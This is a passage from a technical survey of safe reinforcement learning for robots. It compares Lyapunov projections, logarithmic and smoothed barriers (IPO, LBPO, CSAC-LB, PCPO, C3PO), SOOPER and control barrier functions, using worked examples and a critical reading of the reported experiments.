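One remedy restricts the change in θ at each update. Write h(s) for the direction in parameter space in which the expected future cost of the choice in state s rises fastest. For a small change from the baseline's parameters θ_B, the rule is approximately

> (θ − θ_B) · h(s) ≤ e in every state s.

An algorithm could enforce this by checking only the worst state. But the worst state can switch abruptly as θ changes, which makes gradient methods unstable. Chow and colleagues replace the worst state with an average over sampled states:

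> (θ − θ_B) · (average of h(s)) ≤ e.

This no longer enforces the rule in each state. Suppose an update raises the expected cost by 0.05 in one sampled state and lowers it by 0.03 in another. The average increase is 0.01, so the update passes with e = 0.01, even though the increase in the first state is five times the allowance. The total cost may still stay within the limit if the robot keeps visiting both states equally often, but it can exceed the limit if the new policy visits the first state more often.

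The averaged rule turns out to be a familiar one. Dividing it by 1 − γ and inserting the formula for e gives

> C(π_B) + (θ − θ_B) · (average of h(s)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

This is the linear constraint that CPO uses. CPO also has a line search, which shortens an update until the estimated cost is within the limit. Chow and colleagues conclude that CPO without this search is a special case of parameter projection. Their derivation also penalises the KL divergence between the old and new policies, since the averaged rule is only reliable for small policy changes. They call the two versions of parameter projection SDDPG and SPPO, after the underlying algorithms, DDPG and PPO.

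### Action projection

The other remedy corrects each action rather than θ. The policy network proposes an action a_θ, and a final layer moves it to the nearest action that satisfies the rule in the current state. Dalal and colleagues introduced such a *safety layer* in 2018 for limits on single steps. Chow and colleagues used the Lyapunov budget to adapt it to a limit on the whole episode.

Finding the nearest permitted action is easy if the cost critic is replaced by a straight-line approximation around the baseline's action a_B. Let g be the critic's gradient there, which shows how much the expected future cost rises with each control. The corrected action is

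> a = a_θ − λg, where λ = max(0, [g · (a_θ − a_B) − e] / (g · g)).

If the proposal is within the allowance, λ is 0 and the action stays the same. Otherwise, the layer moves the action against the gradient until the predicted increase in cost is exactly e. The 2019 preprint has a plus sign before λg, which would make an unsafe action worse. The 2020 version has the correct minus sign.

Take a robot with two controls, left turn and forward drive, and e = 0.01 as above:

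1. The baseline's action is (0, 0.2), so the robot moves slowly straight ahead. The network proposes (0, 0.7).
2. The gradient is g = (−0.03, 0.04). Turning left lowers the expected cost, and driving faster raises it.
3. The proposal raises the predicted cost by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, which is 0.01 too much.
4. Since g · g = 0.0025, λ = 0.01 / 0.0025 = 4. The correction −4g is (0.12, −0.16).
5. The robot carries out (0.12, 0.54), so it slows down a little and turns left. The predicted increase is now 0.01.

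The formula is differentiable almost everywhere, so the network can train with the safety layer in place. The 2020 version can also move the proposed action part of the way towards the baseline's action before correcting it, which gives up some reward for safety. The versions with action projection are called SDDPG-a and SPPO-a.

Action projection keeps a separate rule for every state, but each rule is only as accurate as its straight-line approximation. If the robot's slow baseline action leaves it well short of a hazard, the gradient at that action may be close to zero. The layer would then allow a much faster action, even if it takes the robot into the hazard.

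### Results on four locomotion tasks

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 10 random seeds each.

| Task | What has a cost of 1 | Maximum steps | Limit with DDPG | Limit with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe: a two-legged robot runs | Each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle: a point robot runs in a circle | Each step outside a central strip | 65 | 7 | 7 |
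| Point-Gather: a point robot collects apples | Each bomb collected | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather: a four-legged robot collects apples | Each bomb collected | 500 | 10 | 5 |

The Lyapunov algorithms quickly brought the cost under the limit and kept it there, whereas with the Lagrangian method the cost moved above and below the limit. The Lyapunov algorithms did better in six of the eight combinations of task and base algorithm. In the three of these that used DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned much less reward than at least one Lyapunov algorithm. In the three that used PPO, it broke the limit during training when the Lyapunov algorithms did not. In the other two combinations, both on the Point-Circle task, the methods performed about equally with PPO, while with DDPG the Lagrangian method earned far more reward but broke the limit more often.

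Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and broke the limit less. Chow and colleagues present this as an advantage over CPO, but they ran SPPO, which has no line search, in place of the original CPO. The experiments therefore compare two Lyapunov algorithms with each other and provide little evidence of how either would perform against CPO with the line search.

Tuning also makes the results look safer than learning on a real robot would be. For each algorithm, the researchers searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and reported the run with the best combination of reward and cost. A real robot would also have to carry out the discarded runs, including any violations in them. One of the settings was whether to use recovery steps like CPO's, so the curves do not isolate the effect of the Lyapunov rule.

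### Robot navigation, in simulation and in an office

The next task was closer to practical use. A simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal that it could not see, 5 to 10 metres away, in a 22 by 18 metre building. It had no map, only a noisy laser scanner that measured distances in 64 directions. The cost depended on the robot's speed during collisions, so ramming a wall added much more cost than brushing against it. The cost limit was 100.

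Every algorithm settled above the limit, including the Lyapunov ones, which in theory should stay within it. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the neural networks, randomness in the task and a limit that may have been too strict. The Lyapunov algorithms still reached the goal more often before using up the limit than the Lagrangian method or plain DDPG did. They kept this lead in a larger building of 60 by 47 metres with goals up to 15 metres away, although all success rates fell with distance.

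Chow and colleagues then put the SDDPG-a policy on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can travel at 7 kilometres per hour. It drove 500 metres through an office, completing 12 short trips five times each. It avoided furniture and people walking past, and when it could not find a clear path, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing through. Unlike in simulation, it also wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped. The test shows that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real robot, but it does not show that a real robot can learn safely, because this one was no longer learning.

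### Where the proof no longer applies

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee", because the algorithms do not account for errors in the neural networks. The proof fails at five points.

| Departure from the theory | Algorithms affected | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic error | All | An estimated budget can be lower or higher than the true one |
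| Linearisation | Both projections | The straight line can miss a rise in cost away from the baseline |
| Averaging over states | Parameter projection | Safe states can hide unsafe ones |
| Distillation | Safe DQN and safe DPI | The network only imitates the permitted choices, and only on sampled states |
| No safe starting policy | All | The first budget has no slack to divide |

Small errors add up over an episode. Suppose the rule fails by at most ε in every state, so that L(s) + ε ≥ c(s) + γE[L(s′)]. Unrolling this inequality as in the exact proof leaves an extra ε at each step:

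> C(π) ≤ L(s₀) + ε + γε + γ²ε + … = L(s₀) + ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state can add 1 to the total cost, so a policy with a limit of 2.5 could have a total cost of 3.5. This calculation applies to errors from the critic, the linear approximation or distillation, but not to averaging over states, which does not bound the excess in any single state.

Critic errors are also unlikely to cancel out. Among the permitted actions, the algorithm picks the one with the highest expected reward. A risky shortcut is therefore more likely to be permitted and then chosen if the critic underestimates its cost than if it overestimates it.

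If the baseline breaks the limit, the slack is negative and so is e. In every state, the rule then requires a safer action than the baseline's, and there may not be one. In the formula for action projection, a gradient near zero would make the correction very large. Chow and colleagues instead recommend recovery steps whenever the current policy exceeds the limit. They also suggest training with a stricter limit, d(1 − δ), where δ is a safety margin. A margin of 10 per cent would lower a limit of 2.5 to 2.25. The margin would have to be 40 per cent to cover the error calculated above, and in practice nobody knows ε.

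Kushwaha and Biron add that projections can bias the gradients used to train the policy and slow its convergence. They also call the need for a safe initial policy a critical gap, particularly for real robots, whose failures are expensive.

### Repairs from 2026

The most complete fix replaces the Lyapunov function with a check on each action. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts from a cautious policy, the *prior*, which comes from a simulator or old data. It also learns a model of how the robot moves, using an ensemble of neural networks, and treats the model's predictions as uncertain where the networks disagree.

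SOOPER's cost critic is deliberately pessimistic. It adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of every predicted step, so that its estimate is an upper bound on the true cost. Let Q⁺(s, a) be this estimate for taking action a once and following the prior from then on. At step t, the robot may take the action only if

> discounted cost so far + γᵗ × Q⁺(s, a) < d.

Otherwise the prior chooses the action. Suppose the limit is 2.5 and the robot has used 1.0 of it after 50 steps, when γᵗ is about 0.605. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 2.0 gives a total of 1.0 + 0.605 × 2.0 = 2.21 and passes. If the model is less certain and the estimate is 3.0, the total is 2.82 and the prior chooses the action.

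This check evaluates the critic at the action the robot is about to take, so it needs no linearisation, averaging or distillation. It allows for critic error by overestimating cost. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the model's uncertainty bounds, but disagreement between neural networks only estimates those bounds. The penalty in the theorem is also large, because it contains the factor γ / (1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. The prior could therefore take control even when uncertainty is slight.

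To keep the robot from relying on the prior forever, SOOPER trains its policy inside the learned model and ends each simulated episode where the prior would take over. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there, so it learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely earn more by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states helps the robot collect data that reduces the uncertainty and permits more actions.

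SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks, whose dynamics differed from those the prior had trained on. Wendl and colleagues also used it to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the limit while learning and ended with roughly twice the prior's reward. Unlike the Fetch test, this experiment provides evidence about violations during training on real hardware.

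Lagrangian methods also face errors similar to those from the critic and distillation. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses a method that updates the policy and the multiplier together, with separate terms for critic error and for the error of fitting a policy network. Its guarantee applies to the final policy instead of an average over all policies from training. The guarantee requires both errors to be controllable, which is true in certain structured problems but hard to establish for a large neural network.

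SOOPER still needs a prior that meets the limit before learning begins, under every model plausible at that point. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) studies an easier problem, in which the agent knows exactly where each action leads and only has to learn which states are safe and rewarding. Even there, the agent needs a set of starting states known to be safe. Without one, it could not certify any state as safe at the outset, and nothing would constrain its first action.

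## What does a logarithmic barrier change in training?

A *logarithmic barrier* penalises cost before the agent reaches the limit, whereas the Lagrangian method starts to raise the penalty only after the agent has broken it. The barrier is a term in the training objective that falls towards minus infinity as the estimated cost nears the limit, so each further unit of cost lowers the objective more the closer the policy is to the limit. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds such a term to PPO. Its full name, interior-point policy optimization, comes from a classical family of optimisation methods that approach the best solution from inside the permitted region.

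### The IPO objective and the parameter t

The ideal penalty would be zero for every policy within the limit and infinite for every other policy. Gradient methods cannot use it, because it is flat on both sides of the limit and so gives no direction for improvement. IPO replaces it with a smooth curve:

> maximise L(π) + log(d − C(π)) / t.

L(π) is PPO's usual objective, which estimates how much reward a small policy change would add. The difference d − C(π) is the slack, and t is a positive number the researcher chooses. In each round, the agent collects episodes with its current policy, estimates the reward and cost terms from them, and takes a gradient step on the whole expression.

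One more unit of cost lowers the barrier term at a rate of 1 / (t × slack). With t = 20:

| Slack | Value of the barrier term | Gradient (price of one unit of cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | −0.15 | 1 |

The barrier's gradient plays the same role as the Lagrange multiplier λ, but it depends only on the current slack, so it does not lag behind changes in the cost.

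The barrier is infinitely high at the limit, but the middle column shows that it rises slowly on the way there. Going from a slack of 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the objective by only about 0.12. This is a weakness because a gradient step has a finite length and can cross the limit, and IPO's update doesn't check whether it does. CPO's line search does check, though it uses estimated costs.

### How much reward the barrier gives up

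In the two-route example, the robot takes the short route with probability p, which gives a reward of 6 + 4p and a cost of 40p under a limit of 25. Reward therefore rises by 0.1 per unit of cost. The barrier stops p from increasing at the point where the penalty also rises by 0.1 per unit of cost. For t = 20, this happens at a slack of 0.5.

| t | Slack left over | p | Reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
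| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.6125 | 8.45 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.62375 | 8.495 | 0.005 |

The loss is exactly 1/t in each row. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it is never more than m/t, where m is the number of cost limits. For a single limit, the proof goes as follows:

1. At the best policy for the barrier objective, the gradient is zero. The reward gained from a little more cost equals its price, 1 / (t × slack).
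2. Set λ to this price. The same policy then satisfies the condition for maximising the Lagrangian objective, reward minus λ × (cost − d).
3. The value of that objective is the policy's reward plus λ × slack, and λ × slack is 1/t.
4. For any other policy within the limit, the Lagrangian objective is at least as high as the reward. So no such policy can earn more than the barrier policy's reward plus 1/t.

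Liu and colleagues assume that the best policy for the barrier objective stays strictly below the limit. Their second step also requires a global optimum, and a zero gradient may mark only a local one. A zero gradient is enough in the linear program over visit counts, where reward and cost are both linear, but not for the parameters of a neural network. The theorem applies to PPO's clipped objective, which approximates the reward near the current policy, and it does not bound the cost of any policy during training.

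With a larger t, the policy loses less reward, but in the experiments it also converged more slowly. The difficulty is that the policy settles closer to the limit, where a small change in slack changes the gradient a great deal. With t = 200 in the example, a cost increase of 0.025 doubles the gradient. Belouadah and colleagues describe the drawback of a large t as steeper gradients near the limit, but at any given slack, the gradient is smaller when t is larger.

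### IPO against CPO and a Lagrangian method

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with CPO and with PDO (primal-dual optimization), a Lagrangian method that they ran with the same PPO objective as IPO. The tasks were Point-Gather with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, Point-Circle with a limit of 5, and HalfCheetah-Safe with a limit of 50. Over ten random seeds, CPO converged faster, but IPO ended with higher reward and lower cost.

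PDO matched IPO's final policy on Point-Gather but fluctuated more during training. On Point-Circle it performed worst of all the methods, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a bad initial multiplier and learning rate, both set to 0.01. The comparison therefore reflects tuning as much as the methods themselves, but easier tuning is part of the case for IPO. IPO's reward and cost both rise with t, so a researcher can find a good value by repeatedly halving the search range. PDO has two settings that affect the outcome and can't be tuned by such a simple search.

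In a Point-Gather test that allowed one bomb per episode, the limit was too loose to affect reward, and IPO and CPO both earned about as much as algorithms that ignore cost. CPO's cost rose from about 0.8 bombs per episode at the start of training to 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25 because the barrier rewards lowering cost even when the limit is already met. IPO also handles several limits by adding one logarithm for each, and it met two limits at once in three variants of the task.

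### What happens at and beyond the limit

A negative number has no real logarithm, so the IPO objective is undefined for a policy that breaks the limit. Computing it produces an error value that then spreads to every parameter of the network. Using the gradient formula alone also fails. If the cost is 0.5 over the limit, the slack is −0.5 and the weight on cost becomes −0.1, so the update would reward the agent for breaking the limit further.

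This can happen at the first update. The random starting policy in Point-Gather collected about 0.8 bombs per episode, eight times the limit of 0.1 in the main experiment. The published algorithm has no step for this case.

Noise in the cost estimate causes the same problem for policies that do meet the limit. For example, the robot at p = 0.6125 might estimate its cost from 100 episodes. Its true cost is 24.5, and the true weight on cost is 0.1.

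- If 58 of the episodes use the short route, the estimated cost is 23.2 and the price is 0.028.
- If 62 do, the estimate is 24.8 and the price is 0.25.
- If 63 or more do, the estimate is at least 25.2 and the logarithm is undefined. This happens in about four batches out of ten.

One way to cope is to take smaller steps near the limit. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2024) presents LB-SGD, an algorithm for problems in which an agent has only noisy information about how close it is to the limit. LB-SGD follows the gradient of a logarithmic barrier with an adaptive step size. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023), Ni and Kamgarpour apply it to CMDPs, aiming to meet the limit throughout learning. They calculate the step size from cautious estimates of the slack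 and of how fast the cost could rise.

In the analysis, the number of samples needed for this kind of caution grows with the inverse fourth power of the slack. If 100 episodes were enough at a slack of 5, a slack of 0.5 would require a million. The guarantee also depends on technical conditions on the class of policies, and the first policy must already be within the limit because the barrier is undefined otherwise.

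### LBPO puts the barrier on the Lyapunov rule

IPO has one barrier for the whole episode. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, put one in every state instead. Their method, LBPO, takes over the Lyapunov rule from Chow and colleagues, by which an action may raise the expected future cost by at most e compared with the baseline's action. As before, e is the discounted slack times 1 − γ. Chow and colleagues enforced the rule by projection, while LBPO adds this penalty to the quantity it minimises:

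> −β log(e − [Q_C(s, π(s)) − Q_C(s, π_B(s))]).

Q_C is the cost critic, and β sets the strength of the barrier. As the increase in cost approaches e, the penalty goes to infinity. A larger β keeps policies further from the limit, which leaves room for errors in the critic.

Each round consists of three steps:

1. Run the current policy for 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. Estimate its cost, and from that e, and train the reward and cost critics.
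2. Take the gradient of reward and barrier together, with the current policy as the baseline, and move in that direction as far as a bound on the KL divergence allows.
3. Shorten the step until the new policy also satisfies the Lyapunov rule.

Taking the gradient at the baseline ensures that the logarithm is defined in every state, provided e is positive. The new policy and the baseline are still identical at that point, so the increase in cost is zero.

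The barrier is less specific to each state than the formula suggests. Before cost has increased, the penalty's slope is β/e in every state. The update direction therefore depends on reward minus β/e times cost, as in a Lagrangian method whose multiplier depends on the current slack. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, a discounted slack of 1 gives e = 0.01 and a multiplier of 0.5. If the slack falls to 0.1, the multiplier rises to 5. Differences between states affect only the step length, through the line search.

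### LBPO on twelve Safety Gym tasks

Sikchi and colleagues trained each method for 20 million steps on the Goal and Push tasks at levels 1 and 2, with all three robots and a cost limit of 25. Each cell in the table gives the fraction of policies during training that exceeded the limit, then the final policy's return (its total reward) as a share of the return from PPO, which ignores cost. SDDPG is the action-projection version of the Lyapunov method, and BACKTRACK is a simple test rule described below.

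| Task | PPO with a multiplier | CPO | SDDPG | BACKTRACK | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.48 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.45 | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.03 |
| PointPush1 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.14 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.59 | 0.19 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.68 |
| PointPush2 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.21 | 0.36 / 0.22 | 0.77 / 0.41 | 0.00 / 0.36 |
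| CarGoal1 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.89 / 0.08 | 0.54 / 0.10 | 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.03 / 0.38 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.61 / 0.07 | 0.57 / 0.17 | 0.68 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.21 |
| CarPush1 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.23 / 0.87 | 0.01 / 0.49 |
| CarPush2 | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.03 / 0.43 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
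| DoggoGoal2 | 0.45 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DoggoPush1 | 0.56 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| DoggoPush2 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On the eight Point and Car tasks, about 6 per cent of LBPO's policies broke the cost limit on average, compared with 55 per cent for CPO and 49 per cent for SDDPG. LBPO also had a higher return than CPO on all eight tasks and a higher return than SDDPG on seven. PPO with a multiplier had a higher return than LBPO on five of the eight, but about half its policies broke the limit.

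The Doggo rows are weak evidence for LBPO. No method earned more than 8 per cent of PPO's return there, and LBPO earned at most 1 per cent. CPO and SDDPG also stayed within the limit, and a robot that starts from a safe policy and learns almost nothing can stay within it without a barrier. Only PPO with a multiplier often broke the limit, in 34 to 90 per cent of its policies.

PointGoal2 is an exception for a different reason. Sikchi and colleagues could not find a policy within the limit even when they trained for low cost alone, so LBPO had no safe baseline to start from. If the baseline's cost exceeds the limit, e is negative and LBPO's logarithm is undefined, as in IPO. The published algorithm assumes that each round starts from a safe policy, which was false about a third of the time on this task.

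### The BACKTRACK test

CPO and SDDPG restrict updates while the policy is within the limit and switch to recovery steps when it is not. Sikchi and colleagues, whose number includes one of CPO's designers, suspected that the recovery steps did most of the work. They tested this with BACKTRACK, which has no restricted updates at all:

- If the latest policy is within the limit, the next update maximises reward and ignores cost.
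- If the latest policy breaks the limit, the next update minimises cost and ignores reward.

Both updates use the same bound on policy change as LBPO. BACKTRACK earned an average of 45 per cent of PPO's return on the Point and Car tasks, compared with 21 per cent for CPO and 30 per cent for SDDPG, but 68 per cent of its policies broke the limit. Sikchi and colleagues counted recovery steps over the first 400 updates and found that CPO and SDDPG often took about as many recovery steps as BACKTRACK.

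They conclude that recovery is enough to explain how the two established methods perform, but the table supports a weaker claim. CPO had fewer violations than BACKTRACK on seven of the eight tasks, and SDDPG had fewer on six, with a large gap on CarPush2 (0.23 against 0.79). Restricting the updates reduced violations by about a fifth for CPO and a quarter for SDDPG, but most remained, and both methods lost a good deal of reward.

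### How far to trust the LBPO comparison

Sikchi and colleagues trained one policy to minimise cost for each task and started LBPO and the other safe methods from it, which makes the comparison fairer. They say this is why their results for CPO differ so much from those of Ray and colleagues, who did not start from safe policies. Training the starting policy can itself break the cost limit, and LBPO's fractions of 0.00 suggest that the count of violations excludes this stage. For a real robot, Sikchi and colleagues propose starting from a simple hand-designed controller.

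The results are averages over three seeds, and the tables don't report spread. Small differences in return, such as 0.48 against 0.45 on PointGoal1, could be due to chance, but a gap like 0.04 against 0.79, repeated in the same direction across tasks, is unlikely to be.

SDDPG's results are less certain than CPO's because the original code was unavailable, so Sikchi and colleagues wrote their own. In their version, each new policy contains a projection layer that depends on all the earlier policies. To avoid storing them all, they trained a plain network to imitate each projected policy, and they acknowledge that imitation errors led to frequent violations. A different implementation might have done better. Sikchi and colleagues also tuned LBPO's β, using 0.005 for most tasks and up to 0.01 for the others. LBPO explored with a small fixed amount of noise, while CPO and PPO learned how much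 noise to use.

The measure favours LBPO, which aims for a cost below the limit. CPO aims for the limit itself, so estimation noise alone would put it slightly over about half the time, and the measure counts a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 100. The experiment does not show whether CPO would have done as well with a stricter limit, such as 20.

Sikchi and colleagues also tested the effect of noise directly, in a small experiment that varied the number of samples used to train the cost critic. A point moves on a plane for ten steps, and its reward and cost both equal its distance from the origin, so more reward always means more cost. With fewer samples, violations by CPO and SDDPG increased quickly, while LBPO was affected much less. This fits the idea that staying away from the limit leaves room for critic errors, although any other safety margin might do the same.

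### CSAC-LB replaces the barrier's steep end with a straight line

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a barrier meant to work even when the policy breaks the limit, as a randomly initialised network often does. Capping the penalty at a large value would avoid an undefined logarithm, but the capped penalty would have zero gradient, so it would not push a policy far beyond the limit back towards it.

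They adopt a remedy from work by Kervadec and colleagues on image analysis networks. The curve stays logarithmic up to a point just short of the limit and continues from there as a straight line. Write x for the cost minus the limit, so that x is negative while the limit holds:

> penalty(x) = −(1/μ) log(−x) if x ≤ −1/μ², and μx − (1/μ) log(1/μ²) + 1/μ otherwise.

The two pieces of the penalty meet at a slack of 1/μ², where both have slope μ. Once the slack falls below that value, each additional unit of cost adds μ to the penalty, however large the violation. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the penalty therefore grows linearly with the violation, although they describe the growth as exponential.

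This curve still charges a little for cost far below the limit, which could make the final policy too cautious. CSAC-LB, the algorithm in the paper, therefore shifts the curve. It sets x to −1 for any cost within the limit and to the excess minus 1 for any cost above it. With μ = 2, the value they use, the price of cost is:

- 0 anywhere within the limit
- 0.5 just above it
- 1 at an excess of 0.5
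- 2 at an excess of 0.75 or more.

With the shift, the penalty begins only when the policy crosses the limit, whereas an ordinary barrier discourages the policy from approaching it. CSAC-LB is therefore closer to a fixed penalty for violations, and it can fail in the same way. If an extra unit of cost brings more than 2 units of reward, the policy does better by breaking the limit. Zhang and colleagues state, without printing a proof, that their objective loses no reward compared with the constrained problem. They do not aim for zero violations during training because they want the agent to explore both sides of the limit so that its critic learns where the limit lies.

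CSAC-LB builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer and adds a bonus for random behaviour. It applies the barrier penalty to the expected future cost from every stored state. This is stricter than a CMDP, which limits only the expected total cost from the start.

### CSAC-LB's experiments, in simulation and on a robot

Zhang and colleagues first ran PointGoal1 for 3 million steps with five seeds. SAC with a multiplier and CSAC-LB both learned good policies, but SAC with a multiplier got worse later in training. Most of its stored steps involved no violation, so the multiplier drifted down, in many runs almost to zero, and the cost stopped influencing the policy. CSAC-LB has no multiplier that could drift. Plain SAC with a penalty of 30 for a violation and a CVaR method both stayed where they started.

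The harder task was to make a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, move with as little energy as possible while staying within 20 per cent of a target speed. CSAC-LB learned to walk when the target was 0.375 metres per second and to gallop when it was 0.9. SAC with a multiplier learned only to hold the robot's starting pose at either target, and no other method worked at both.

The researchers then transferred the policies to a real A1 without further training. Only the CSAC-LB policy produced normal walking. It accelerated less than in simulation because the simulator did not model the robot's rubber feet properly. As with the Fetch robot in the previous section, all the learning and violations took place in simulation.

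These results show more clearly that the penalty can help an agent learn a difficult task than that it keeps the agent within a limit. The Lagrangian baseline's settings could also explain why it failed to move, since Zhang and colleagues re-implemented all the baselines and trained them with the same hyperparameters.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* finds that algorithms learning from a replay buffer significantly underestimate cost and break the limit as a result. In the version of CSAC-LB published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues train two cost critics and use the higher estimate to make underestimated violations less likely. They report consistently high returns within the limits.

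### An early penalty with a ceiling on its price

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same smoothed curve without the shift, so the penalty starts before the policy reaches the limit. Its algorithm, PCPO, has a parameter τ in place of μ. The next table gives the penalty per unit of cost in the three methods when the parameter (t, μ or τ) is 2.

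| Cost compared with the limit | IPO | CSAC-LB | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 below | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 below | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 below | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 above | Undefined | 1 | 2 |
| 2 above | Undefined | 2 | 2 |

PCPO predicts the new policy's cost as CPO does. It then takes the step that most improves reward minus penalty while keeping the KL divergence within a bound. A noisy estimate can still change the penalty per unit of cost, but only up to τ.

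PCPO also adds a bonus to the reward when the policy is near the limit. The bonus grows with the absolute value of an action's cost advantage relative to the slack, and is meant to direct exploration to the actions that matter most for safety. A turn into a hazard zone therefore earns the same bonus as an equally large turn away from one, and only the penalty distinguishes the two. Yang and colleagues nevertheless say that the bonus does not reward unsafe behaviour.

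The theory for PCPO is weaker than IPO's. Yang and colleagues bound the lost reward by m/τ plus a term for the bonus, but their proof in the 2025 preprint of *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* assumes that the best policy of the original problem approximately satisfies the optimality condition of the penalised one, which is close to assuming the result. They also state that PCPO's total violation is always lower than that of Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without bound. This cannot be true in general, because both totals are zero if the limit is so loose that no policy breaks it.

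The experiments are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots on Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks with six seeds. They set each limit at half the cost that an agent incurred when trained without a limit. The Lagrangian method in the table combines a multiplier with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which, like CPO, bounds the KL divergence of each update.

| Robot | Limit | PCPO: return / cost | TRPO with a multiplier: return / cost |
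|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,342 / 239 | 1,307 / 259 |
| Walker | 333 | 3,572 / 313 | 2,785 / 295 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,752 / 449 | 3,444 / 467 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,747 / 432 | 3,303 / 515 |

PCPO's final cost was 3 to 6 per cent below the limit on every task, and it had the highest average return of the methods whose average cost was within the limit. IPO's final cost was above the limit on three of the four tasks. On HalfCheetah, the Lagrangian method's returns varied widely between seeds, with a 95 per cent interval of ±1,634. On Hopper, the two methods' returns are too close to tell which is higher.

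Yang and colleagues present the comparison with the Lagrangian method as a test of the early penalty, but PCPO also has the bonus, so the table cannot separate their effects. The limits are also loose. A limit of 450 lets the robot exceed the speed threshold on almost half the steps of a 1,000-step episode, and PCPO's margin of 18 is nearly as large as the customary limit of 25 on navigation tasks. However, the researchers also tested two robots on the circle task, where PCPO's cost stayed under the limit throughout training.

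### A barrier that recedes

PCPO's ceiling removes the undefined values, but the policy still loses reward by stopping short of the cost limit. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) object that any fixed barrier changes which policy is best. In the two-route example, the best policy under the barrier moves from p = 0.5 through 0.6125 to 0.62375 as t rises from 2 to 200. This sequence is called the *central path*, and it ends at the true optimum. Their algorithm, C3PO, approximates the path without using a logarithm.

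C3PO lets each update use a fraction w of the remaining slack without penalty, and penalises any predicted increase in cost beyond that. With w = 0.5 and a slack of 5, the first update may add 2.5 to the cost, the next 1.25 and the one after that 0.625. The policy can get as close to the limit as maximising reward requires, but it approaches more slowly as the slack shrinks. The rule is also defined above the limit. If the estimated cost is 4 over, the penalty applies until the predicted cost has fallen by 4.

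Milosevic and colleagues argue that approaching the limit slowly also helps the policy earn more reward, because a neural-network policy that reaches the limit too early can get stuck in a local optimum that is safe but earns little. C3PO still uses a finite penalty and an estimated slack. It permits unsafe policies during training and aims mainly for a final policy that meets the limit.

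## What do control barrier functions guarantee that a limit on average cost does not?

A *control barrier function* (CBF) restricts the robot's actions at every step, whereas a logarithmic barrier shapes the policy during training, through an estimate of its average cost. Despite its name, a CBF contains no logarithm. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on a set of safe states, and the robot may take only actions that keep it in that set. If the CBF's assumptions hold, the robot never enters an unsafe state, even in the first episode of training. A policy that meets a limit on average cost can still enter unsafe states in every episode.

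### The condition and its proof

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use the version for discrete time steps. In state s, the robot may take an action only if the next state s′ satisfies

> h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to danger, each step may use up at most a fraction η of what is left. With η = 0 the distance may never shrink, and with η = 1 the robot may go right up to the edge in one step.

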